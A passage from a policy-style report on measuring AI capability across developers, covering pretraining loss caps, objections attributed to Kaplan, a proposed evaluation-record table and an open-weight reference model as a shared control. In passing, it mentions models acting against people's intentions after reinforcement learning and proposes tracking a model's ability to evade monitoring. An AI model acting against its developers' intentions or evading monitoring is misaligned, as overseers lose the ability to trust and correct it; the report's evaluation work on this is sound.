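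Tracking a trend within one company requires less agreement between firms, because only that company's method has to stay the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks it would be fine to begin with such trends. But he mentions a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for a change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which would mean that figures from before and after the change are not comparable. OpenAI has acknowledged that its test text is small.

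#### Kaplan's objections

Even a perfectly standardised loss would leave out part of what makes a model capable. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on tasks such as writing code. Pretraining loss doesn't measure this stage. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, using Anthropic's scores for overall capability:

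| Comparison | Pretraining loss | Capability scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Almost equal | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, the more capable model.

Kaplan also objects that a company could change its training so that the loss got worse but the model did not, and so stay under a limit while giving up almost nothing. He expects a limit on pretraining to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk that models will act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would track loss alongside a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

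Pachocki's proposal already allows for "other measurements", so the two men disagree mainly about how much weight to give loss. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* offers some evidence on this. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that it would, especially if a cap led companies to put more effort into the later stages of training. The result was similar whether the test text was code, web pages or a mixture. This is mildly encouraging for a shared measure, because it suggests that the choice of text may affect trends less than levels.

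Kaplan's alternatives would bring back the problems of ordinary benchmarks. Two companies could use different prompts, tools and numbers of attempts to measure a model's capability or how well it evades monitoring, so they would need a common record of how they ran each test.

### A minimum evaluation record

The EvalEval Coalition asks developers to disclose the settings that affect whether others can repeat a test: decoding (how the model picks each token), reasoning budget, output length, harness and version, context handling, test set and attempts. The table combines this list with the fields in Every Eval Ever. "Inference" marks additions that come from neither source.

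| Field | Source | Why analysts need it |
|---|---|---|
| Model, exact version, and the service that ran it | Every Eval Ever (service optional) | To know what the tester tested |
| Benchmark, version and subset, with a hash of each question | Every Eval Ever (hashes optional) | To compare answers to the same questions |
| Harness and version | Every Eval Ever (required, but may be "unknown") | To explain gaps like LLaMA's |
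| Prompt, including any solved examples | Every Eval Ever (optional) | To repeat the test |
| Reasoning budget, output limit and temperature | Both (optional) | To compare models at similar effort |
| Number of attempts, and how the tester combined them | Number: both (optional); combination: inference | To separate "ever right" from "always right" |
| Tools, scaffold, and limits on time and cost | Every Eval Ever (optional) | To separate the model's ability from its equipment |
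| Scoring rule and any AI judge | Every Eval Ever (judge optional) | To rescore answers in the same way |
| Safeguards on or off | Inference | To separate what a model can do from what users can get |
| Who ran the test, and their link to the developer | Every Eval Ever (required) | To allow for self-reporting |
| Score, number of questions and margin of error | Every Eval Ever (only the score is required) | To judge whether a gap could be chance |
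| Answer and score for each question | Every Eval Ever (optional) | To apply a new case definition later |
| Score of a reference model in the same set-up | Inference | To measure the effect of the set-up |

Benchmark scores are less precise when there are fewer questions. With 200 questions, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way, so a rival's lead at 84% could be due to chance.

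Developers could not publish the questions and answers from tests of dangerous abilities, because some would help an attacker. They could still exchange hashes of the questions, which would show whether they had used the same ones, and give the full records to a government institute or another neutral body.

### An open-weight model as a shared control

The reference model in the last row would serve the same purpose that drug companies hoped pooled control animals would. Each developer would run the same open-weight model through its own harness, prompts and scoring rule, alongside its own model. If the reference model's score differed between developers by more than chance could explain, the difference would have to come from the set-up.

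| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Own model | 80% | 75% |
| Reference model | 60% | 50% |
| Difference | 20 points | 25 points |

Developer A's model has the higher score, but A's set-up seems more generous. B's model did better relative to the reference model.

Developers can all download the same model weights and rerun the model years later, whereas each laboratory has different control rats. But the subtraction in the table is valid only if a set-up helps every model equally, and it may not, as the results for the two Claude models on CORE-Bench Hard showed. A control run is therefore better for detecting differences between set-ups than for correcting for them. It would also be of little use if the reference model failed every question, as an older open model might on the hardest tests. Developers would have to replace the reference model from time to time and run the old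 and new models side by side for a while.

No developer or standards group appears to have proposed this as a routine part of reporting, so the idea is inferred from the other industries. Existing work comes close, since the national institutes chose an open-weight model for their joint exercise and Ivanov measured perplexity on open-weight models.

OpenAI and Anthropic could also use an open-weight model as a shared control when comparing perplexity, without revealing their private text. Each would publish the model's loss per byte on its own test text. If the loss were 0.30 on OpenAI's internal code and 0.36 on Anthropic's text, Anthropic's text would be about 20% harder for that model to predict. The correction would be rough because the model might be unusually good at code, so the companies would do better to use several reference models and check whether the results agree.
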